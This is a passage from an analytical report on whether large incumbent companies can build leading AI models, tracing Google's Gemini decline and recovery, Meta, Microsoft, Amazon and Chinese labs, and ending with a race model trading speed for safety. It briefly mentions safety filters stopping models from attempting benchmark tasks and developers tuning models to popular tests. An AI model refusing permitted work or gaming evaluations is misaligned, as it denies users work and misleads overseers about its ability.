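The last premise of the case for the incumbents is that they can organise their compute, money, research and data into the best model. Google's record over the past year is the best-documented test of this premise. Google had the top model on at least two rankings in November 2025, had fallen to eighth or ninth place by August 2026, and was first again on one of those rankings in late October. It owned more AI chips than any other company throughout. Google and its rivals all kept adding chips, and this steady growth can't easily explain why Google fell and then recovered.

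### Gemini 3 and the missed deadlines

Gemini 3 Pro led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 23 days from 18 November 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis also had Google at the top of its index "for a brief moment", according to its chief executive, Micah Hill-Smith, quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", as Google's management had done over ChatGPT three years earlier. Even Kan and colleagues, who became Google's harshest critics, thought Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world that November.

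Google presented a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines. Google released three smaller "Flash" models in the meantime. By early August the strongest of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and one or two Chinese labs, according to Hill-Smith. Kan and colleagues put Gemini eighth or ninth, depending on the counting method. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) estimated that Google was about 12 months behind the frontier, compared with six to nine months in June.

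Accounts of what happened to Gemini 3.5 Pro conflict. Kan and colleagues wrote on 7 August that Google had silently cancelled it, but a Google spokesperson told Nolan the same week that the company was still testing it. According to FutureSearch, Google seems to have scrapped the underlying model and built another because the first did badly at coding. Google's next flagship release was from the Gemini 4 generation.

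### The reorganisation of 5 August

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a title nobody now holds, and became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's first chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the lab day to day as a senior vice president who reports to Sundar Pichai.

Jeff Dean left Google the same day after 27 years, along with Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. They founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research, with Google as an investor and compute supplier. Noam Shazeer had already left for OpenAI in June, within a day of John Jumper's move to Anthropic. Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu had led Gemini together, so the project lost three of its four leaders in about two months. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the August news, a loss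 of roughly $200 billion.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London, where Hassabis works, to Google's California headquarters, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step" in a gradual trend. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. But the new arrangement puts one person in charge of Gemini, reporting to one superior who also controls Google's chips.

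### What the hiring data can show

Famous departures are a poor measure of how a large lab is doing. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a broader measure from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten firms. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. The ratios for 2025 were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

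A ratio of two hires per departure still means DeepMind is growing. The ratio also depends heavily on how fast a company expands. Suppose two labs have 1,000 researchers each and both lose 100 in a year. To grow by 10%, the first must hire 200 people, a ratio of 2 to 1. To double in size, the second must hire 1,100, a ratio of 11 to 1, although its staff are no less likely to leave. Zeki's figures for annual growth in research and engineering staff are 152% at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind, so much of the difference between their ratios probably comes from hiring.

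The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also be too high, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted Brain's staff as new arrivals. Zeki compiled the data in August 2026, so the last quarter was incomplete.

Zeki reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and only 15.6% of those who joined. Their share fell, but their number probably didn't. If two people joined for every one who left, about 31 such specialists arrived for every 19 who left. But the ratio counts a new graduate the same as Noam Shazeer, so it can't show whether DeepMind replaced the skills it lost.

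FutureSearch cites an analysis by Mike Frantzen, who compared 157 releases of frontier models with 171 moves by senior staff. Labs that lost more senior people went on to build better models than similar labs that lost fewer, apparently because other labs recruit from the most successful ones. This correlation doesn't show that departures help, but it is a good reason to doubt that the June and August exits doomed Gemini, as are Google's releases that autumn.

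### Gemini 4

Published dates for Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the new models, vary because Google launched it twice. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu announced it as "rolling out soon", and only selected users got access (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) also describes the two-week wait. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) dates the worldwide release to a Wednesday, which matches the day of the announcement but not 13 October, a Tuesday.

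Three more models were released by 18 November. The table shows the scores Artificial Analysis published on or near each launch date, but omits one of the three models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

| Model | Launch | Access at launch | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Selected users, then everyone on 13 October | 50 | Sixth on 27 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Selected users | 59 | First |
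| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Everyone | 61 | Third |

Argon only partly restored Google's position. Google advertised Argon's first place on the Vals Index, which covers finance, law, tax and coding, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). FutureSearch records that Argon entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in ninth place. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests behind its index on 27 October, and Argon ranked sixth on the new version, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the tests changed, the move from ninth to sixth does not show whether Argon had improved.

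Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Carbon scored highest on four of the index's nine tests. It also came second to Opus 5.5 on a separate index for coding agents, where Google had long done badly.

Carbon led Opus 5.5 by only one point on the Artificial Analysis index, and that lead depended on how rarely Carbon guesses. The index gives 5% of its weight to a model's tendency to admit that it doesn't know a fact. When they didn't know a fact, Carbon guessed 11% of the time and Opus 5.5 guessed 50% of the time, a difference worth about two points on the index (39 × 0.05). Admitting ignorance is a useful habit, but without that component Opus 5.5 would have stayed ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 12 days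 after Carbon, and it was first by the time Artificial Analysis next reported its top-ranked models.

### Why Google fell behind

Google's neglect of coding best explains the timing of its slide. All three current DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed it for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, and one traced the mistake to the summer of 2025. Google could still produce an excellent general model in November despite that mistake, then lose ground as Claude Code, Codex and the office tools built on them made coding agents more important, which is roughly what happened. FutureSearch's account of the scrapped model also ties the lost months directly to coding. Google's spokesperson acknowledged that the company had to improve at coding.

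Product duties help explain the neglect. According to the same engineer, Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. This is a variant of the replacement effect, in which the older business influences what the lab works on even after the company has decided to compete. Product duties can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind had the same duties when it built Gemini 3, and OpenAI lost focus to side projects in 2025 even though it had no search traffic to protect.

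Divided leadership is also a weak explanation for why Google fell behind, because the same leaders in the same two cities had produced the world's best model months earlier. It more plausibly slowed the response once the coding problem was clear. The engineer said that months pass before anyone notices such a problem, and "then it also becomes political". Four people led Gemini, most of DeepMind's top managers worked in London, and Google had been moving some reporting lines away from Hassabis. Staff said they seldom saw Hassabis, and contrasted him with co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on Gemini. Google replied that Hassabis was present and covered both time zones.

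Burnout looks mostly like a consequence of Google falling behind. The engineer who described 60-hour weeks said people worked them because they felt they had to catch up. Many departures also came after Google had fallen behind, although Kan and colleagues say Google lost many reinforcement learning researchers before the summer. Those losses could have made the coding problem worse, since coding agents depend on reinforcement learning. A dispute over Google's April agreement to supply Gemini for classified military work also hurt morale, but it began after rivals had overtaken Gemini 3.

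### Why it recovered

The reorganisation can't have produced the base model behind Google's recovery, because FutureSearch dates the start of Gemini 4's pretraining to late July, before Kavukcuoglu gained his new authority on 5 August. Google must have settled the design, data and chips for that run while Hassabis and Dean were still in charge, probably with Shazeer's help, since he left only in June. Google announced Argon eight weeks after the reorganisation, and Carbon took first place four weeks later. The 2023 merger, by comparison, took almost two years to produce results.

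New management may have mattered more for Carbon, which scored nine points more than Argon only four weeks later. Argon's 50 points would have left Google well short of first place. Artificial Analysis lists the same standard price for both models and nearly the same cost per task ($7.68 for Argon and $7.76 for Carbon), so Carbon was probably not a much larger model. Better reinforcement learning could account for the gain, and Kavukcuoglu could direct staff and chips to it from August. But he was already chief technology officer and a leader of Gemini before then, so it is hard to say how much difference his promotion made.

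The gain could also have come from letting the original run continue. FutureSearch expected a run of this size to take at least 100 days, so it would have ended in early November at the earliest. If it did, Google must have made Argon, and probably Carbon, from unfinished versions of the base model, and part of Carbon's advantage came from additional training. Argon may instead have come from a shorter run than FutureSearch expected.

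Kavukcuoglu himself credits AI-assisted research. Google said that its engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code when they used Argon, and had to withdraw nearly a third fewer changes. Argon could have helped Google build Carbon and Neon, which would fit the pace of four models in seven weeks. But it can't have helped build Argon from scratch, when Google had only its earlier, weaker coding models. Anthropic and OpenAI were also using better agents for their research. AI-assisted research may therefore explain why every lab sped up in 2026, but it explains less well why Google gained on the others.

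The dates therefore suggest that Gemini 4 came mainly from work begun before the reorganisation, though the other explanations may account for part of the jump from sixth place to first. FutureSearch reports that Google gave this run its largest compute budget ever, which complicates the test of the fifth premise because Google's most important resource did not stay constant. Some of the recovery may instead support the premise about compute, and the argument that chip orders take years to improve models.

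Google's year is still evidence that an incumbent's resources don't reliably produce the best model. Choosing the wrong priority in 2025 set Google back for most of 2026. Google could survive that mistake, but a dedicated lab that fell to eighth place for half a year might have lost the customers and investors it needed to pay for its next attempt.

### Two forecasts from August

Kan and colleagues made the boldest prediction about Gemini, writing two days after the reorganisation that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero". Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index 82 days later. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of zero for an event that happens scores (1 − 0)² = 1, the worst possible result.

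On 26 November SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the forecast, conceded its mistake, though it could have argued that Carbon led only one index, by a single point, and only for selected users. "Clearly we were wrong," wrote Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, adding that progress at DeepMind had sped up over the previous few months. They had also thought it likely that both Meta and SpaceXAI would overtake Google by the end of 2026, but in November Google was ahead of both on the Artificial Analysis index and on SemiAnalysis's own test.

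That test, GDPx, consists of 206 very hard tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was the best model from any other company, in fifth place with 10.9%, just ahead of Neon with 10.1%. Safety filters stopped the OpenAI and Anthropic models from attempting some tasks, so the gap in ability may be wider. SemiAnalysis therefore still considers Gemini "decisively behind" in nearly every field. It chose those fields because it expects frontier models to be most valuable there, and Google might do better on a broader test.

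The forecast also rested on a doubtful diagnosis. Kan and colleagues blamed Google's slow and timid culture, so they rejected the argument that a new team might do better. But Google planned Gemini 4 and began training it under that same culture.

FutureSearch expected a comeback, but much later than it happened. In August its median date for the general release of Gemini 4 was 15 June 2027, with an 80% interval from mid-March 2027 to mid-February 2028. Google released the model eight months before the median date and five months before the start of the interval. FutureSearch did better on a looser question, giving a 72% chance that a Gemini 4 model would be among the top five on the Artificial Analysis index before 2028. The Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.72)², or about 0.08.

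FutureSearch had based its estimate on typical durations: at least 100 days of pretraining, several months of further training and a 30-day federal review. Allowing for the possibility that Google would do the later training on unfinished versions of the model barely changed the estimate. FutureSearch also took into account its June forecast that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out around 1 July. When Google missed even the late end of that forecast, FutureSearch concluded that delay was now normal at the company. General industry opinion, which clustered around November and December 2026, was much closer.

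A second forecast proved wrong even sooner. On 16 October, three days after Argon's general release, FutureSearch expected a Gemini model to top the index in about November 2027, but Carbon did so 12 days later. FutureSearch now expects a Google model that anyone can use to reach the top around June 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to October 2028. FutureSearch was right, at least in the short run, that coverage in August exaggerated the harm from the departures. Researchers who left that summer had already contributed to Gemini 4, so the next generation will be a better test of what Google lost.

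### The ranking in late November 2026

Anthropic leads on both general indexes, with OpenAI second and Google third or lower.

| Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Best Gemini 4 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174, first | Roughly level, second | Outside the top two on 17 November |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 64, first | About 62, second | Neon, 61, third |

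Google has not regained the lead on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.2 took the record from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 169 points, and Hong names Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two. Neon came out a day after Hong's article, but it is unlikely to have changed the order because it scores only a point above Carbon on the other index. Small differences also mean little. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than Epoch AI's later figure. Lee also found that it led in mathematics while Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, was better at software engineering, a difference that a single total does not show.

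Google is closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places Neon just behind Astra. FutureSearch counts the two as tied, three points behind Anthropic. Neon compares best on price. As a coding agent, it scores 59 at $6.86 per task, while Fable 5.2 scores 58 at $15.47.

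Google's models have also done well at improving through practice, an ability AI systems have mostly lacked. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play a board game ten times. Neon, Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially from one game to the next.

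## Other platform companies that tried to build or buy a leading lab

Google might be a special case, because it had to merge two laboratories and protect an enormous search business while it built its models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had about as much money as Google but different histories. All three have bought vast numbers of chips and hired well-known researchers, yet none has led the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta has probably come closest to the frontier.

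### Meta's second attempt

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download the trained models and run them on their own chips. It had entered a special conversational version of one of them, Maverick, on the ranking site now called Arena, where it came second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta postponed the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and never released it. In May 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper, published in 2023.

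Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to buy a new AI team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made its head, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Zuckerberg also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. According to CNBC, Sutskever refused, and Meta hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. The press reported that some researchers were offered hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. According to Epoch AI, Zuckerberg also delivered soup by hand to some of the people he wanted to hire and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute".

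Wang ran the new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a small group inside it built the largest models. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks, and in October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs, mostly in its older AI teams. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research group in 2013, announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

The first model, Muse Spark, appeared ten months after the Scale AI deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated 8 April 2026, calls it the first step in a planned series of larger models. On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its fourth model in five months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that only two Claude models scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. The version that earned that score was available only to Meta's partners.

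Meta's strongest models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three points above GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Unlike Llama, both models are closed.

Muse Wonder Full may have lost that high rank when the tests changed. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the new ranking included Muse Wonder Full, the model fell from three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to at least seven behind. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44 in November at $6.95 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Argon's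 score of 50 had cost $7.68 per task.

A model can fall like this if its developer trained it heavily on the kinds of task found in popular tests. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. Meta scored Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks it had targeted late in training and on tasks it had not, while increasing each model's reasoning time. Both models improved on both sets, but at any given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than Muse Spark 1.3's trend would predict. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, the kind of improvement that its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre makes possible. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, so the new index is a harder test.

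Meta has done better with cheap models. Its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes Muse Ember, a model for the repetitive steps in an agent's work. According to Artificial Analysis, Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost and beats a small DeepSeek model that costs four times as much to run. Cheap models are useful to a company with billions of users, whether or not they bring it closer to AGI.

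### Microsoft's claims

Microsoft also began by hiring a team. In March 2024 it paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and took on most of its staff. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. He was responsible for the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and models. The division's first large language model, MAI-1-preview, used about 15,000 H100s and entered Arena's ranking in 13th place in August 2025.

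Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI stopped it from pursuing AGI on its own. Suleyman said the new contract freed Microsoft "to pursue superintelligence independently", in an interview quoted in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Insists He’s Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026). He wants Microsoft to become one of the top four labs. Ali Farhadi, former head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, leads the superintelligence team, whose long-term mission is self-sufficiency, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

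In June 2026 Microsoft said that people preferred its MAI-Thinking-1 model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons and that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding. *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (Tech Times, 2026) pointed out that the result needed neutral replication. A month later Microsoft was using its own models for some app features that had relied on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026).

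Suleyman made a much bolder claim in October, telling staff that a new model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Microsoft's share price hardly moved. *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays a report by Business Insider, says that MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion, about 3%, for each word fragment. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic required.

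If Suleyman is right, Microsoft learned to pretrain a model efficiently within a year of gaining its freedom. But GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best model, since GPT-6 Astra was already available. His comparison also measured how well the models predict patterns in data after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that turns them into useful agents. And he relied on confidential information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

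Microsoft's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026) focuses on price. Microsoft claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of Opus 5.5's coding performance for 5% of the price. The company still listed June's MAI-Thinking-1 as its model for complex reasoning. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so its in-house models can save it money even if they never reach the frontier.

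### Amazon's reorganisations

Amazon created an AGI division in 2023 and put Rohit Prasad, who had run the Alexa voice assistant, in charge. In 2024 it hired the founders of two start-ups, David Luan of Adept and Pieter Abbeel of the robotics company Covariant, along with many of their colleagues. The division launched its Nova models that December. Luan ran a separate AGI Lab in San Francisco, which worked on AI agents.

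Little of that organisation remains. Prasad left at the end of 2025 and Luan in February 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*, and in July Amazon closed the lab and cut jobs in the AGI division. It also stopped developing most of the Nova models, including Nova Omni, which it had launched less than a year earlier. 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型* reports that Amazon moved its engineers and computing power to a single team, Frontier Model Research, under Abbeel. Constantin's *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (2026) describes the change as a bet on one competitive model instead of many.

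That model, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and open weights. Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores next to those of a dozen other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. The table gives the scores for five of the 12 tests.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
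| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public, science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Ergo matches the best closed models on DeepSWE but is far behind them on scientific and very long tasks, which are closer to what an automated researcher would do. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but lost on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the private tests more objective because it keeps their data out of training. Engineers can still favour their own tests without training on them, by choosing the model version that scores best on them. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came fourth among open models and 32nd overall on an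 outside ranking of agents.

Amazon's budget doesn't explain this result. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon forecasts $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, but much of that pays for data centres used by other companies, including Anthropic. An analyst told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone".

### Renting out the chips, or licensing a model

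Elon Musk's lab, now SpaceXAI, was for a time the most successful of the newcomers. It set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and its Grok 4 topped the Artificial Analysis index on release in July 2025. Musk merged the lab with his social network X in 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026. The SpaceX deal valued the lab and network at $250 billion, and by then half of the lab's 12 founders had left.

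SpaceX now rents that data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI reports a major expansion of a second site, so Musk has not given up on Grok. But a company that expected its next model to win would be reluctant to rent its chips to a competitor. The deal suggests that Anthropic could get more value from them than SpaceX's researchers. By November Grok was behind Google's best models on the Artificial Analysis index and SemiAnalysis's test of expert work.

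Apple chose not to compete. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Meta's stake in Scale AI cost as much as about 14 years of Gemini at that price. Apple makes most of its profit from devices, so it can change suppliers if another model becomes much better. But it would depend on another company for AGI, and that company might raise the price or keep its best model for itself.

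### The Chinese contest

China has a second set of platform companies and start-ups, which operate under different conditions. The platform companies Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Baidu have large older businesses. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, competes with them, as do Moonshot and Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University and now calls itself Z.ai.

The platform companies have much more money than DeepSeek. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding experiments, staff and failed attempts.

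DeepSeek nevertheless took the lead in January 2025, when it released the reasoning model R1 with open weights and a description of its methods. Tencent and Baidu added R1 to their own products within weeks. Baidu had long defended closed models, but it opened the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family that June. Alibaba responded more successfully, and in July one of its Qwen models became the strongest open model on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took the top position in November, followed by Zhipu's GLM-5 in February 2026.

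Start-ups also look strongest in late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported, and a Zhipu model was the best open model for computer security in Epoch AI's October data. Dedicated labs have therefore led more often, at least among open models, though Alibaba, a platform company, has also taken the lead. These rankings may overstate the start-ups' strength. Alibaba and ByteDance kept their largest models closed in 2025, and Amazon did not compare Ergo with any model from the four Chinese platform companies.

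ByteDance has had more success with users. Its chatbot, Doubao, overtook DeepSeek's in 2025 to become the most popular in China. As in America, the company with the most popular chatbot was not the one leading in research.

A shortage of advanced chips reduces the advantage that China's platform companies get from having more money than start-ups. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the limits several times. Without those limits, Alibaba could use its profits to buy many more Nvidia chips than Moonshot could. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money, only the embargo on advanced chips. His hedge fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls began. The platform companies still have far more chips than the start-ups, but they also need them for their apps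 and cloud customers, as Google does.

Open release helps a small lab in a different way, because other companies can run its published models on their own chips. The lab can become widely known without paying for all that inference, but it loses income and exclusivity. Engineers at Alibaba and Moonshot can study the weights of each other's models, Qwen and Kimi, the day they appear. In the earlier model of a compounding lead, this raises the rate of copying, so any lead within China is short.

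Chinese labs also learn from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another start-up, MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. Copying is easier than discovery, so a contest among followers is weak evidence about who would reach AGI first. Still, the followers trail the leader by only about 40 points on Arena, which means voters would prefer the leader in about 56% of direct comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400))).

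Some Chinese platform companies, like Google with Anthropic, have invested in labs they compete with and stand to gain if those labs succeed. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it owned about 36% of Moonshot, and both Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu.

### What money bought

Platform companies could buy chips within months, at least outside China, and could often hire individual researchers within weeks. Developing training methods that worked took longer. Meta took ten months to release its new team's first model and about 15 months to reach the top three of a major index, even though it could hire people who had built the leading models elsewhere.

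Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory (1993), named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, helps explain the delay. In the model, a product depends on many tasks, and a mistake in any one of them can ruin it. Suppose a training run needs 20 tasks to go well, and an average team gets each one right 95% of the time. The run then has a 36% chance of succeeding (0.95^20). Giving three of the tasks to stars who never make mistakes raises that only to 42% (0.95^17), while improving the whole team to 98% raises it to 67% (0.98^20).

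The numbers are invented, and a real training run can recover from many mistakes. But the example shows why a team that has already trained several models together may be worth more than a few brilliant recruits. Its members know which data caused trouble last time and which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish either. A recruit knows only about the parts he or she worked on, and that knowledge may depend on software the new employer doesn't have.

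DeepSeek's success supports the same conclusion. Liang hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities instead of famous researchers from abroad. Amazon hired established researchers from Adept and Covariant, then lost or reassigned the people in charge before their work had matured.

Meta's progress is the best evidence against overstating this. The people Meta hired did bring methods with them, and the delay was shorter than the two years Google needed after its merger. Musk's lab started from nothing, with founders from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and built a leading model in a little over two years. Keeping a team together may be harder than assembling one, although FutureSearch's data on departures from frontier labs suggest that departures don't explain every decline.

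None of these companies bought a leading lab outright. They hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept, Covariant and Scale AI, none of which had the best model of its day. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, but even the richest incumbent can't buy Anthropic now, because its value is too high and its founders control the votes.

### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of the incumbents can reply that these labs are very young. The table shows how long other organisations took to reach the top of a major index.

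| Organisation | Starting point | First time at the top | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founded in early 2021 | March 2024, Epoch Capabilities Index | About 3 years |
| Google DeepMind | Merger in April 2023 | March 2025, Epoch Capabilities Index | 23 months |
| xAI | Founded in March 2023 | July 2025, Artificial Analysis | 28 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Scale AI deal in June 2025 | Not yet | 18 months so far |
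| Microsoft's superintelligence effort | New contract in October 2025 | Not yet | 14 months so far |
| Amazon | AGI division in 2023 | Not yet | About 3 years so far |

It is too early to rule out Meta or Microsoft by this standard. Meta would match Google's pace if it took the lead by May 2027, and Anthropic's if it did so by the middle of 2028. It reached joint second place on one index 18 months after Llama 4, sooner than most observers would have expected in 2025.

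The argument that the lab is still young works less well for Amazon. Its lab is five months old if counted from the July 2026 reorganisation, but the earlier teams had the same parent and the same money. Meta had also been doing AI research for 12 years before it started again. The restarts are part of the evidence on how well incumbents organise research, since a company that replaces its lab every two years will always have a young one.

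The delay matters more if AGI is near. If it arrives in 2028, as some company leaders expect, Meta and Microsoft have time for perhaps two or three more generations of models in which to gain on rivals that are also speeding up. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, they could fail, reorganise and try again several times, as long as their shareholders kept paying for it.

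## How the rivalry affects speed and safety

If Meta, Microsoft or Amazon catches up, more companies will be competing at the frontier. Competition has already made AI develop faster. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two labs. ChatGPT pushed Google into releasing a chatbot it had held back, and Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare a "code red". Competing companies may also take fewer safety precautions to save time.

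### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can gain speed by giving up safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

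A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company would behave this second way even without hating its rival if it counted only its own profits and expected to end up with nothing after either a rival's success or a disaster.

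Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and because winning is worth 1, it gains about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have a reason to cut safety.

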